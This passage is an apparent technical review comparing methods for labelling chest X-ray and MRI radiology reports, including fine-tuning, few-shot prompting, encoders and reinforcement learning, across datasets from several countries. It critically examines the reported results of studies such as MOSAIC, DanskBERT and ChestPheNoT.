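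The two studies therefore conflict only over Llama 2 70B on Beth Israel reports, where it did better than CheXbert in one and worse in the other. CheXbert also labelled cardiomegaly most reliably on Beth Israel reports, with a precision of 0.854, compared with 0.541 on NIH reports. CheXbert was initialised from a model trained on intensive-care notes from Beth Israel, which may have helped, though neither study tests this.

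## Models fine-tuned on one Boston hospital and tested on Spanish, French and Danish reports

The comparisons so far used English reports from American hospitals and set one small fine-tuned encoder against much larger prompted models. For the MOSAIC project, Schiavone and colleagues prompted nine open generative models, both without examples and with three examples, and also fine-tuned each one on reports from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They tested every version on reports in English, Spanish, French and Danish.

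Excluding the Boston test reports, which come from the same collection as the training reports, fine-tuning does only about as well as prompting with three examples. It still beats zero-shot prompting, by a wide margin for most of the small models. The paper's averages include the Boston test reports, and in them fine-tuning beats prompting with three examples for all nine models.

### Nine models, each used in three ways

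The nine models have between 3 billion and 70 billion weights. Six are general models: Meta's Llama 3 at 3B, 8B and 70B, and Google's Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. The other three have extra medical training. Mmed-Llama-8B is a multilingual medical version of Llama. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced the other two, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, which are versions of Gemma 3 for medical text and images. Schiavone and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 for privacy reasons.

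They used 535 hand-labelled reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Beth Israel collection, for fine-tuning, another 50 for monitoring the training and 100 for testing. These 685 reports are nearly all of the 687 gold-labelled Boston reports on which Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert.

The training used rank-stabilised low-rank adapters, which add (α/√r)BA to a weight matrix W, where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. Ordinary adapters add (α/r)BA, which makes the update shrink too much as the rank grows. With α = 128 and r = 64, the multiplier is 16 instead of 2. Fine-tuning on a single consumer graphics card took about 14 minutes for the 4B MedGemma and 34 minutes for Gemma-12B.

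All prompts were in English, whatever the language of the report. Each listed the findings and asked for the status of each as a number, in JSON, a structured text format. The meaning of the numbers depended on the dataset. In the Boston prompt, 1 meant present, 2 absent, 0 uncertain and −1 not mentioned. The Spanish and French datasets record only positive mentions, so their prompts allowed only 1 and −1. The Danish prompt allowed 1, 2 and −1.

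These changes could easily cause a fine-tuned model to make errors. The prompt used in training on Boston reports gave "The cardiac contours are stable" as an example of a 0, but the French and Danish prompts gave it as an example of a 1. The example sentences all came from the Boston labelling rules, so even the zero-shot prompts for other countries contained a few phrases from the Boston dataset.

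For three-shot prompting, Schiavone and colleagues drew three labelled reports at random from the training portion of the dataset they were testing on. For Danish reports, the prompt therefore included three Danish examples labelled under the Danish scheme. The fine-tuned model was trained on 535 labelled reports, none from Denmark. The experiment thus compares a few local examples with many from elsewhere. To use the three-shot method, a hospital would need to label only three of its own reports.

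The main score is macro-F1 for findings marked present, on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not measure whether a model correctly recorded a finding as absent, and fine-tuned models missed many statements that a finding was absent in the Danish reports.

### Scores at home and away

These are the results for four of the nine models. The last column is a new average that leaves out MIMIC-CXR.

| Model and method | MIMIC-CXR (English) | PadChest-GR (English) | PadChest-GR (Spanish) | CASIA-CXR (French) | DanskCXR (Danish) | Mean without MIMIC-CXR |
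|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, zero-shot | 55 | 61 | 53 | 69 | 62 | 61.3 |
| MedGemma-4B, three-shot | 59 | 77 | 72 | 82 | 65 | 74.0 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned | 88 | 74 | 71 | 82 | 58 | 71.3 |
| Llama-8B, zero-shot | 54 | 77 | 69 | 70 | 61 | 69.3 |
| Llama-8B, three-shot | 61 | 76 | 67 | 75 | 63 | 70.3 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 86 | 78 | 71 | 77 | 65 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-12B, zero-shot | 65 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 69 | 75.0 |
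| Gemma-12B, three-shot | 70 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-12B, fine-tuned | 84 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 69 | 76.5 |
| MedGemma-27B, zero-shot | 70 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 72 | 77.5 |
| MedGemma-27B, three-shot | 69 | 83 | 84 | 78 | 76 | 80.3 |
| MedGemma-27B, fine-tuned | 87 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 70 | 79.3 |

Fine-tuning raised MedGemma-4B's score on the Boston reports to 88, 29 points above its three-shot score. This was the highest Boston score in the experiment, level with that of a model almost seven times its size. On the other four test sets, the same fine-tuned model ranked sixth of nine, eight points behind the fine-tuned MedGemma-27B. A developer choosing a labeller by its Boston score would have picked MedGemma-4B, but several other models would have worked better for a Spanish or Danish hospital.

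Schiavone and colleagues suggest that MedGemma-4B reaches expert level, because its weighted F1 on their Boston test was 0.88 and CheXbert's published score was 0.798. The comparison is unfair because MedGemma-4B was trained on 535 labelled Boston reports and CheXbert on none. Their test also has just 100 reports, and only seven are positive for pneumothorax.

In the published five-dataset averages, MedGemma-4B scores higher with fine-tuning than with three-shot prompting, 75 to 69. Without the Boston dataset, MIMIC-CXR, it scores lower with fine-tuning, 71 to 74. On the same four datasets, fine-tuning beats three-shot prompting for all four Llama-based models, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. For the five Gemma-based models, it ties once and loses four times, by at most 2.8 points. Schiavone and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the models generated their answers with some randomness, so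 the smaller differences could easily be noise.

The advantage over zero-shot prompting is much clearer. Fine-tuning on Boston reports raised every model's average score on the other datasets. Four small models gained about 10 points or more, including Mmed-Llama-8B, which gained the most at 25 points. The other five models gained between one and four points. The small models probably improved partly because they learned how to do the task at all, since Mmed-Llama-8B had returned unusable output for up to 17% of the reports in a dataset when given no examples. Including three examples in the prompt nearly always fixed that problem too.

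Medical training mattered less than model size. MedGemma scored half a point to three points higher than plain Gemma on the recomputed averages, and Mmed-Llama-8B did worse than plain Llama-8B with every method.

### French improved and Danish mostly did not

The effect of fine-tuning differed sharply between French and Danish reports, which the averages don't show. On French reports, every fine-tuned model matched or beat its three-shot score and beat its zero-shot score by at least five points. On Danish reports, seven of the nine models scored four to seven points below their three-shot scores after fine-tuning, and only Llama-3B and Llama-8B improved on theirs. Four models, including both MedGemmas, also fell below their zero-shot scores on Danish.

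Language is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the French and Danish results, but the French task was also closer to the Boston one. CASIA-CXR has five findings: cardiomegaly, mass, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax. All except mass are on the CheXpert list that the models had trained with. The Danish task used 14 findings from a separate scheme, which has its own category for infiltrate. Llama-8B was one of the two models that fine-tuning helped on the Danish task, although Schiavone and colleagues, citing the model's documentation, report that it had no explicit training in Danish.

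Invalid output explains part of the fall for the smallest Gemma models. After fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B returned invalid JSON for 11.6% of the Danish reports and Gemma-4B for 10.3%, whereas with three examples both had almost no failures. Schiavone and colleagues filled in missing findings with a default, usually "not mentioned". If MedGemma-4B had kept its three-shot precision and recall, both 65, but lost all the labels for 11.6% of the reports, its F1 would have dropped to about 61, more than half of the way to the 58 it scored. A hospital could catch these failures by checking the format, then run the model again. But Gemma-12B produced no invalid answers after fine-tuning and still lost six points, so its drop must have another cause.

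Schiavone and colleagues don't report giving the fine-tuned models three local examples, though a hospital with a ready-made labeller and a few labelled reports could easily try this.

The abstract of *CASIA-CXR* (2024) describes the French reports as "originally written in French", so they were not machine-translated from English. But Schiavone and colleagues say that each report is labelled with exactly one of the five findings. A radiologist may well describe both an effusion and an enlarged heart in the same report, and a labeller that found both would then have one marked wrong. This may partly explain why no model scored above 83 before training on CASIA-CXR itself.

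### The same patients in Spanish and English

The Spanish and English versions of PadChest-GR are the best test of language in the experiment, because only the language differs. With zero-shot prompting, Llama-3B scored 21 points lower in Spanish than in English. The gap was eight points for Llama-8B and MedGemma-4B, three for Gemma-12B and zero for Gemma-27B and MedGemma-27B. Only the models with up to 12 billion weights and, with prompting, Llama-70B did consistently better in English, although Schiavone and colleagues write that models "consistently perform better" on the English version. With three examples, the two 27B models did slightly better in Spanish.

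The way the texts were produced affects how to interpret the gap. *PadChest-GR* started from Spanish reports that physicians had already labelled sentence by sentence. GPT-4 used each report and its labels to write a separate Spanish phrase for each label, then translated the phrases into English. Two radiologists then reviewed each study using the original report and both versions of the phrases, and a panel of three senior radiologists settled disagreements. *NEJM AI* has since published *PadChest-GR*.

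The labels therefore came before the text, so a labeller that names the finding in one of these phrases is partly recovering the label GPT-4 was given. In one published example, the phrase is "Elongación aórtica", the translation is "Aortic elongation", and the finding is "aortic elongation". Because the prompt lists the findings in English, a labeller can sometimes solve the English version by matching words. This overlap, rather than the models' weaker Spanish, may explain some of the advantage of English. But the translations didn't always match the names of the findings. For example, GPT-4 sometimes translated the Spanish word for consolidation literally, as "condensation".

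The test is also easier than labelling ordinary Spanish reports. Schiavone and colleagues used 2,930 of the 4,555 studies in PadChest-GR. Since 3,099 are abnormal and 1,456 are normal, they probably left out the normal ones. They also describe the text as sentences about abnormalities, which would leave few denials such as "no pleural effusion" for a labeller to misread. The pair gives a good estimate of how much harder short Spanish phrases are to label than their English translations, but not of how well a model would label a full Spanish report.

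### What happens as training datasets are added

Schiavone and colleagues next fine-tuned three of the models on a growing mixture of datasets. Each cell in this table gives the score for MedGemma-4B, then for Gemma-12B.

| Training data | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest-GR (English) | PadChest-GR (Spanish) | CASIA-CXR | DanskCXR | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR only | 87 / 84 | 74 / 80 | 71 / 76 | 82 / 81 | 58 / 69 | 74 / 78 |
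| + PadChest-GR in English | 78 / 85 | 92 / 95 | 84 / 91 | 83 / 80 | 65 / 70 | 80 / 84 |
| + PadChest-GR in Spanish | 80 / 84 | 93 / 95 | 92 / 94 | 83 / 79 | 61 / 69 | 82 / 84 |
| + CASIA-CXR | 76 / 84 | 92 / 94 | 89 / 94 | 99 / 99 | 66 / 69 | 84 / 88 |
| + DanskCXR | 76 / 85 | 93 / 95 | 91 / 94 | 99 / 99 | 82 / 86 | 88 / 92 |

Adding the English version of PadChest-GR to the fine-tuning data (second row) raised the Spanish score by 13 points for MedGemma-4B and 15 for Gemma-12B, although neither model had been fine-tuned on any Spanish. Adding the Spanish version raised the scores by a further 8 and 3 points. Llama-8B followed the same pattern, with gains of 14 and then 9 points. The models' initial errors on the Spanish reports therefore came mostly from a lack of training on this dataset's 49 findings, short phrases and rules for when a finding counts.

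This reading holds only if none of the English training reports are translations of the Spanish test reports. Schiavone and colleagues list a single training/test split for both languages, which suggests that they kept those translations out of the training set. They don't say whether they also kept all of each patient's studies on the same side of the split, as the official PadChest-GR split does. If they didn't, a patient's earlier report in the training set could have helped the models label a later one in the test set.

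The French and Danish columns show how little carries over from other people's datasets. Gemma-12B scored 81 on French reports after training on Boston alone, then 80 and 79 as the PadChest-GR reports came in. It reached 99 only when the mixture included French reports from CASIA-CXR. On Danish it had scored 69 before any fine-tuning, and after more than 10,000 reports from Boston, Spain and CASIA-CXR it still scored 69. Adding 1,600 Danish reports took it to 86. (How few Danish reports would have been enough is a separate experiment.)

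The two smaller models did worse on the Boston reports (MIMIC-CXR) as new datasets were added to the training mixture. MedGemma-4B fell from 87 to 76 and Llama-8B from 86 to 76, while Gemma-12B held steady. Schiavone and colleagues call the loss slight and suggest that the Boston reports, which made up less than 5% of the mixture by the end, had become too small a part of it. But MedGemma-4B had already lost nine points after the first addition, when Boston reports were still about a fifth of the mixture, and with 100 test reports some of the change must be chance. In a later talk, *Multilingual Radiology Report Classification*, Elliott, one of MOSAIC's developers, describes the improvements as additive, with no apparent interference between datasets. Of the three models, this holds only for Gemma-12B, which the talk uses as its example.

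The paper's abstract reports a mean F1 of 88 across five chest X-ray datasets for a system built on MedGemma-4B. The model reaches 88 only in the last row of the table, after training on data from all five, so it would be a mistake to expect the same score on a sixth dataset that it wasn't trained on.

It also doesn't quite come from the final version of MOSAIC. Schiavone and colleagues mark the fourth row, which leaves Danish out of the training data, as the configuration used for MOSAIC, and Elliott describes the 4B and 12B models as fine-tuned on English, Spanish and French. In that row the 4B model averages 84 and the 12B model averages 88. Both models were trained on four of the five test datasets. On the fifth, DanskCXR, the 4B model scored 66 and the 12B model scored 69.

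Elliott aims for MOSAIC to work in any major EU language, but says data were available to evaluate it in only four. Danish is the only one of the four that the finished models were not trained on. On Danish reports, the 12B MOSAIC model scored six points lower than plain Gemma-12B prompted with three Danish examples. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint, which the talk still cites as the reference for MOSAIC.

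### A new list of findings in the same language

Another test uses REFLACX, a dataset that is in English like the Boston reports but has different labels. Bigolin Lanfredi and other researchers built it on MIMIC-CXR before the MAPLEZ work. Its annotators rated their certainty about each finding from 1 to 5, and the list of findings changed between two phases of the project. Schiavone and colleagues counted findings rated 4 or 5 as present and those rated lower as uncertain. They describe the reports as taken from MIMIC-CXR, but the reports average just over 200 characters, compared with 760 for the Boston reports, so the format differs too.

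The model trained on all five datasets was tested on REFLACX, then fine-tuned on REFLACX reports and tested again. The first phase had only 68 training reports and the second had 1,046.

| Finding | Phase | True cases in the test | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 1 | 32 | 67 | 91 |
| Consolidation | 2 | 260 | 65 | 92 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Pneumothorax | 2 | 31 | 84 | 93 |
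| Nodule | 1 | 4 | 47 | 60 |
| Hiatal hernia | 2 | 9 | 89 | 100 |
| Emphysema | 1 | 2 or 6 | 71 | 50 |
| Enlarged hilum | 2 | 11 | 74 | 75 |

Consolidation is the most informative row because it has the most cases. The term was not new to the model, which had scored 77 on it in Boston and 100 in the English PadChest-GR, though on only seven and eight cases respectively. It scored only 67 and 65 on REFLACX, which is also in English and derived from the same Boston collection. Training on 68 REFLACX reports raised the 67 to 91.

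A likely reason is that the REFLACX annotators meant something broader by consolidation. They marked it present in about a quarter of the test reports, compared with 7% in the Boston test set. PadChest-GR has separate entries for consolidation, infiltrates and "alveolar pattern", so a model trained on it would learn to apply the consolidation label narrowly. Schiavone and colleagues don't give precision and recall for this finding, which would show whether the model marked too few cases.

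The rare findings support much weaker conclusions. Schiavone and colleagues say that fine-tuning "hurts performance" on emphysema, where F1 fell from 71 to 50. Their text gives six cases, but their table of test cases lists two. Six is more plausible, because no combination of hits and errors on two true cases produces an F1 of 71. With six, a model that finds five and raises three false alarms scores 71. Missing two more, with the same number of false alarms, lowers the score to 50, so the whole decline could come from two reports.

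The model had probably already been trained on enlarged hilum (a widening where the vessels and airways enter the lung) under another name, although Schiavone and colleagues present it, along with emphysema, as absent from the earlier training. They kept the PadChest-GR findings that occur at least 30 times. Applying that cut-off to the published counts leaves 49 findings, the number they report, including "hilar enlargement", with 69 images, and "vascular hilar enlargement", with 193. The model's score of 74 for enlarged hilum before any REFLACX training is therefore poor evidence that it can label an entirely new finding.

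## Labelling Danish reports with local training data

Training on 1,600 Danish reports helped Gemma-12B label Danish reports, while training on thousands of reports from other countries had not. Someone has to label the Danish training reports, so it matters how many are needed. Denmark has unusually good evidence on this because researchers in Copenhagen have tried hand-written rules, small encoders and generative models on Danish reports, partly with the same training and test data.

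### A new labeller for each language

The traditional approach is to rebuild the CheXpert rules in the new language and then train an encoder on their output, as Smit and colleagues did in English. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) carried out the first step for German at a university hospital in Munich, in *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*. German radiologists often rule out a finding without using a negation word, so translating the English rules was not enough. For example, "Herz normal groß" (heart of normal size) means that there is no cardiomegaly. The German labeller therefore has separate lists of phrases for present, absent and uncertain findings. Even so, its F1 for detecting negation on 900 reports was 0.627 for cardiomegaly, compared with 0.981 for pneumothorax.

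Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning*, then trained a German BERT model on 60,071 rule-labelled reports and about 1,000 hand-labelled ones. Mean F1 rose from the rules' 0.91 to 0.94 for detecting mentions, from 0.82 to 0.89 for negation and from 0.51 to 0.61 for uncertainty. The abstract gives the rules' negation score as 0.51, but their scores for individual findings average 0.82. The test set had just 78 reports, so small differences mean little.

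The rule-made labels reduced the need for hand-labelling. A model first trained on them reached 0.93 for mentions and 0.88 for negation with 203 hand-labelled training reports, while a model trained without them reached 0.84 and 0.83 with 810.

For *A Disease Labeler for Chinese Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) had physicians label 24,035 Chinese reports from one Beijing hospital. Their model uses two BERT encoders, one for the report and one for the patient's clinical information, and scored an F1 of 0.943 on 14 labels. A November 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted with at least two examples of each finding, scored 0.901, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.828. The most common abnormality in their dataset is "increased lung markings", which isn't on the CheXpert list, so an English labeller would have no category for it even if the translation were perfect.

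### Half a million Danish chest X-ray reports

Schiavone and several other members of the MOSAIC team had earlier built a similar labeller for Danish reports. For *Effective Machine Learning Techniques for Non-English Radiology Report Classification*, Schiavone, Pehrson and colleagues (2025) collected 547,758 reports written between 2010 and 2019 at 11 Danish hospitals and clinics, and labelled them with rules. Medical staff labelled another 2,475 by hand: 1,600 for training, 125 for monitoring the training and 750 for testing.

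The taxonomy has 49 findings arranged as a tree, so a report of a "diffuse infiltrate" also counts as positive for "infiltrate". Each finding is labelled present, absent or not mentioned, and uncertain findings count as present. The 360 rules expand into about 1.5 million different strings because they cover synonyms, spelling variants and typing errors.

The five encoders, called mBERT, BotXO, MeDa-BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and DanskBERT, have 110 or 125 million weights each. Their underlying designs date from 2018 and 2019. Each encoder first learned to reproduce the rules' labels and then trained on the hand-made ones. These are the results for DanskBERT, which had seen the most Danish text:

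| Labeller | Weighted F1, all 49 findings | Weighted F1, 14 most frequent findings |
|---|---|---|
| Danish rules | 0.667 | 0.846 |
| DanskBERT, hand-made labels only | 0.535 | |
| DanskBERT, rule-made labels only | 0.707 | |
| DanskBERT, both | 0.744 | 0.882 |
| Majority vote of five DanskBERT models | 0.778 | |

Trained on only the 1,600 hand-labelled reports, DanskBERT did much worse than the rules. Many of the 49 findings are rare, so these reports contain too few examples of them for an encoder with no earlier training on the task. The choice of encoder mattered far less than the choice of labels. mBERT, which had been trained on the least Danish text, scored 0.732 with both sets of labels.

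Schiavone, Pehrson and colleagues also varied the number of hand-labelled reports, but the results are hard to interpret. DanskBERT scored 0.707 with no hand-labelled reports, 0.703 with 160, 0.665 with 1,280 and 0.744 with all 1,600. All five encoders did worse with 800 reports than with 480, and the researchers could find no explanation. Using the full set helped, but the results don't show how many reports a hospital would need to label.

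DanskBERT's weighted F1 on this task, which also covers findings that a report describes as absent, was 88. Its F1 on positive mentions alone was 87. The MOSAIC paper cites the 88 as the best result on this task but mislabels it as the F1 for positive mentions. Schiavone and colleagues report 88 and 86 on the same two measures for their 12B model after training on Danish reports, so DanskBERT did equally well with about one-hundredth of the weights. Both models used the 1,600 hand-labelled reports, but DanskBERT also needed the rules and half a million other Danish reports.

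### Epilepsy findings in Danish MRI reports

Beliveau, Kaas and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Radiological Text in Small and Imbalanced Datasets*, compared encoders with prompted models on brain MRI reports from epilepsy patients at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They had 1,122 labelled reports for focal cortical dysplasia (a malformed area of the brain's surface), 904 for mesial temporal sclerosis (scarring deep in the temporal lobe) and 992 for abnormalities of the hippocampus. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. All the models received only the sentences relevant to the finding being labelled.

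The encoders with "extra reports" in this table first trained on 1.2 million unlabelled Danish radiology reports. Scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Use | Cortical dysplasia | Temporal sclerosis | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanskBERT, extra reports | fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, extra reports | fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 examples, English translation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
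| munin-neuralbeagle-7b | 1 to 7 examples, Danish | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| BioMistral-7B | 10 examples, English translation | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The encoders clearly outperformed Llama 3 70B on cortical dysplasia and temporal sclerosis, but only narrowly on the hippocampus task. The labels may explain the difference. For cortical dysplasia, a model had to choose between "negative", "probable", "highly probable" and "positive", and for temporal sclerosis between three such grades. The prompt listed these categories without defining them, so Llama had to infer the boundary between "probable" and "highly probable" from only ten examples, while DanskBERT had about 700 training reports for cortical dysplasia. The hippocampus task had only two categories, normal and abnormal. Much of the encoders' advantage could therefore have come from learning how the annotators graded certainty, although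 poor translations may also have lowered Llama's performance.

Beliveau and colleagues concluded that no model was accurate enough to label reports without supervision. Extra training on 1.2 million local reports helped in most cases, raising DanskBERT's score on temporal sclerosis from 0.81 to 0.88, but extracting the reports from the hospital's systems took about 18 months. All three prompted models date from the first half of 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

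### How MOSAIC adapts to Danish

Models not trained on Danish reports were particularly bad at recording findings as absent. When Schiavone and colleagues trained MOSAIC on Boston reports alone, its F1 for absent findings in the Danish reports was 34. Adding the Spanish and French datasets lowered this to 13, even though the 4B model's F1 for findings marked present rose from 58 to 66.

The likely reason is a conflict between labelling conventions. The prompts for the Spanish and French datasets give "No pneumothorax" as an example of −1, the code also used for findings the report never mentions. In the Danish prompt, the same sentence is an example of 2, meaning absent. After training on thousands of reports labelled the first way, the model seems to have kept using −1 despite the new instructions. This matters only to hospitals that need to know whether the radiologist explicitly ruled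 out a finding. With Danish reports in the training mixture, the 4B model's F1 for absent findings reached 63.

Schiavone and colleagues then tested how much Danish training data the model needs, using 80, 160 or all 1,600 of the hand-labelled reports. They also tried two ways to make better use of these reports: starting from the MOSAIC model already fine-tuned on the Boston, Spanish and French datasets, and having Gemma-27B translate each Danish report into English, then training on both versions with the same labels. Scores are weighted F1 on the 14 most frequent findings.

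| Training | 80 reports | 160 reports | 1,600 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish reports only | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| English translations only | 73 | 74 | 85 |
| Danish reports and translations | 79 | 80 | 86 |
| Other datasets first, then Danish reports | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| Other datasets first, then Danish reports and translations | 82 | 84 | 86 |

With 80 reports, training on the other datasets first made no difference on its own, the translations alone added four points, and the two together added seven. With 1,600 reports, all five methods scored within two points of each other, so both techniques are mainly useful to a hospital with very few labels.

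Schiavone and colleagues highlight the 82 in their abstract, which is only four points below the 86 that the same method achieved with 20 times as many labels. But for the models trained on translations, they also translated the test reports, because this gave better results. A hospital following the same method would have to run every new report through a 27B translation model before the 4B model could label it.

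A training set of 80 reports also contains very few examples of the rarer findings. Consolidation was present in 54 of the 750 test reports, which suggests about six cases in 80 training reports. Another random draw of 80 reports could produce a noticeably different labeller, and the paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated draws.

In a separate test with more set sizes, performance levelled off at 480 reports, or 30% of the training set. At the rates of two other projects, labelling 480 reports would take about 5 to 14 hours, and labelling 80 would take about 1 to 2.5 hours. Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues cite an earlier German project that took 197 hours to label 18,000 reports, or about 40 seconds each. Labelling about 3,000 Danish MRI reports took 90 hours, or nearly two minutes each. Labelling a test set and having a second reader check the labels would take additional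 time.

Schiavone and colleagues also adapted MOSAIC to the epilepsy MRI reports, using 194 for training and 345 for testing. Starting from the model trained on chest X-ray reports improved results for cortical dysplasia and temporal sclerosis but not for the hippocampus. Adding English translations restored the hippocampus score while preserving the other gains. Training on one kind of report can therefore improve labelling of another, even when the findings are unrelated.

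### Eighty labels or three examples

Instead of training a model, a hospital could put three labelled reports in the prompt of a larger one. With three Danish examples, Gemma-27B had a positive-mention F1 of 75 and MedGemma-27B had 76. These scores can't be compared directly with those of the models trained on 80 reports, because the MOSAIC paper gives only weighted F1 for the trained models and only positive-mention F1 for the prompted ones.

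Two fully trained models have scores on both measures. The 4B model has a weighted F1 of 85 and a positive-mention F1 of 82, and the 12B model has 88 and 86. If the gap is also two or three points for models trained on 80 reports, the best method's weighted F1 of 82 would correspond to a positive-mention F1 of 79 or 80, three or four points above MedGemma-27B with three examples. A model trained on the same 80 reports without translations or other datasets would score 72 or 73, below MedGemma-27B.

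This conversion is rough, but it suggests that 80 labels give at best a small advantage over three. The method that performs best with 80 labels also uses a 27B model to translate each report, so it doesn't save on hardware either. The case for training is stronger with several hundred labels. With the full training set, the 4B model that started from MOSAIC reached a positive-mention F1 of 84, eight points above the best prompted model, and it worked on the Danish reports directly.

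### Learning from 32 reports, or from none

BERT-type encoders learn language by filling in missing words. Ordinary fine-tuning wastes some of this training because it replaces word prediction with new classifiers whose weights start out random, as in CheXbert. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) instead treats labelling as filling in a blank. It adds the sentence "The radiology report is related to ___" to the report, and the encoder scores the name of each finding as a candidate for the blank.

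A finding can have several names. For hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, these are "hcc" and "hepatoma". If s(w) is the encoder's score for word w, the score for finding i is

z_i = max s(w), taken over all the names w of finding i.

A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z_i)), converts the score z_i into a probability, and the finding counts as present if the probability is above a threshold. Training adjusts the encoder's existing weights so that the correct names score higher. Each finding's probability is calculated separately, so a report can be positive for several findings at once.

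Lin and colleagues tested the method on 325 English liver CT reports from one medical centre, labelling seven findings. With 32 labelled training reports, ordinary fine-tuning of PubMedBERT, an encoder with 110 million weights, gave a macro-F1 of 58.6. PromptRad raised this to 83.7 with the sentence above and to 89.2 with the best of 100 automatically generated alternatives. GPT-4 scored 88.7 without examples. PromptRad's gain over ordinary fine-tuning was largest for hemangioma, a benign tumour of blood vessels, which had only two or three positive cases among the 32 training reports. The score for this finding rose from 37.7 to 88.4 with the hand-written sentence.

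Above 128 training reports, PromptRad's advantage largely disappears and both methods score above 90. Choosing the best of 100 sentences also requires labelled reports, so 83.7 is the more cautious estimate of performance with 32 labels. A Danish version would need an encoder pretrained on text that includes the Danish names of the findings.

Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, used only synthetic reports for training. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,104 reports in Japanese, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted their sentences into background, positive findings, negative findings and continuations of the previous sentence. This task is simpler than naming each finding, but models trained for it must also work on reports from real hospitals. The researchers trained eight small models on 2,670 of the reports, then tested them on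 100 other synthetic reports and 280 real CT reports from seven Japanese institutions. Radiologists labelled both test sets.

Macro-F1 fell from 0.92–0.94 on the synthetic reports to 0.76–0.79 on the real ones. Recall for positive findings fell from 0.90–0.96 to 0.70–0.73, so the models missed more than a quarter of the sentences that described an abnormality. Precision for the best model, Qwen3 4B, hardly changed, from 0.957 to 0.952. Kikuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned the essential vocabulary of positive findings.

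Precision stayed steady partly because positive findings made up 43% of the sentences in the real test set, compared with 20% in the synthetic one, and precision rises with the share of true cases. The published figures imply that Qwen3 4B wrongly marked about 9 of the 899 sentences without positive findings as positive in the synthetic set, and about 53 of 1,997 in the real one. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 2.7%.

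The drop also varied by institution, with Qwen3 4B's accuracy ranging from 0.742 to 0.884 across the seven institutions. One institution's reports contained image references such as "[#1]", and the program could not read some of the generative models' output for those reports. This happened with 11 of the 40 reports for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Qwen3 4B. The three Japanese encoders, which assign a category directly instead of writing out an answer, had no such failures. The best of them came within 0.01 of Qwen3 4B's macro-F1.

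## A 3-billion-parameter trained model against 70-billion-parameter prompted models

In the MOSAIC experiments, training on Boston reports helped about as much at other hospitals as putting three local examples in the prompt. ChestPheNoT, a labeller by Yu and colleagues, is stronger evidence for training. It has at most 3 billion weights and was trained only on Boston reports. On 200 NIH reports, it identified present findings better than CheXbert and better than a prompted model more than 20 times its size. Both ChestPheNoT and CheXbert were much worse at recording which findings the NIH reports ruled out or left in doubt.

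### Learning from CheXbert's labels

ChestPheNoT writes a record for each finding it identifies, with the finding's name, its status (present, absent or uncertain) and at least one supporting quotation from the report. It covers everything on the CheXpert list except "no finding". The quotations let someone check a label without rereading the whole report, which CheXbert's output doesn't allow.

No human labelled the training data. Yu and colleagues drew 22,000 reports at random from MIMIC-CXR and ran CheXbert on them to get silver labels. They then asked Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, to quote the passages that supported each label. A program deleted every quotation that didn't match the report word for word, and dropped any finding that had no quotation left. This filter may have removed some of CheXbert's mistakes, since a wrong label is harder to support with a quotation.

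Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to reproduce these records. They updated all the parameters, without adapters, over five passes through the data.

The last stage is a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers for each report, rather than learning to copy a given answer as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a program gives each answer a score called a reward. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. A penalty discourages large changes from the starting model.

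The reward for one answer is

R = 0.7 × Match + 0.15 × Format

Match = ½ (c/p + c/t)

Here p is the number of finding–status pairs in the model's answer, t is the number in the silver labels, and c is the number that agree. Match is therefore the average of precision and recall. Format is 1 if the answer is valid JSON and every record has an allowed finding, an allowed status and some evidence, and 0 otherwise. If the silver labels contain findings and the answer contains none, the whole reward is 0, because the model could otherwise earn 0.15 for an empty list.

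Suppose the silver labels for a report contain five pairs. The model gets three right, marks pneumonia as present when CheXbert labelled it uncertain, and leaves out the fifth finding. Then c = 3, p = 4 and t = 5, so Match is 0.675 and the reward is 0.62. If the model had also left out pneumonia, Match would have been 0.8 and the reward 0.71. Including pneumonia raises the expected reward only if the model has a better than 56% chance of getting its status right, so the reward somewhat favours leaving out doubtful findings.

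The reward measures agreement with CheXbert, not with a radiologist, and does not depend on whether the evidence supports the label. When labelling new reports, the model generates five answers and keeps the pairs that appear in at least three. Yu and colleagues used the same five-answer voting for the prompted models.

### Results on three sets of gold labels

The first of the three test sets has 685 of the 687 Boston reports on which Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert, with labels that follow the CheXpert taxonomy. The other two are the MAPLEZ test sets, which the NIH group labelled by its own rules. One has 350 Boston reports, so it differs from the first set in its labelling rules but not its hospital. The other has 200 NIH reports, so it differs in both. No patient in the Boston test sets is in the training data.

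These are the micro-F1 scores for present findings. Each prompted model received one worked example.

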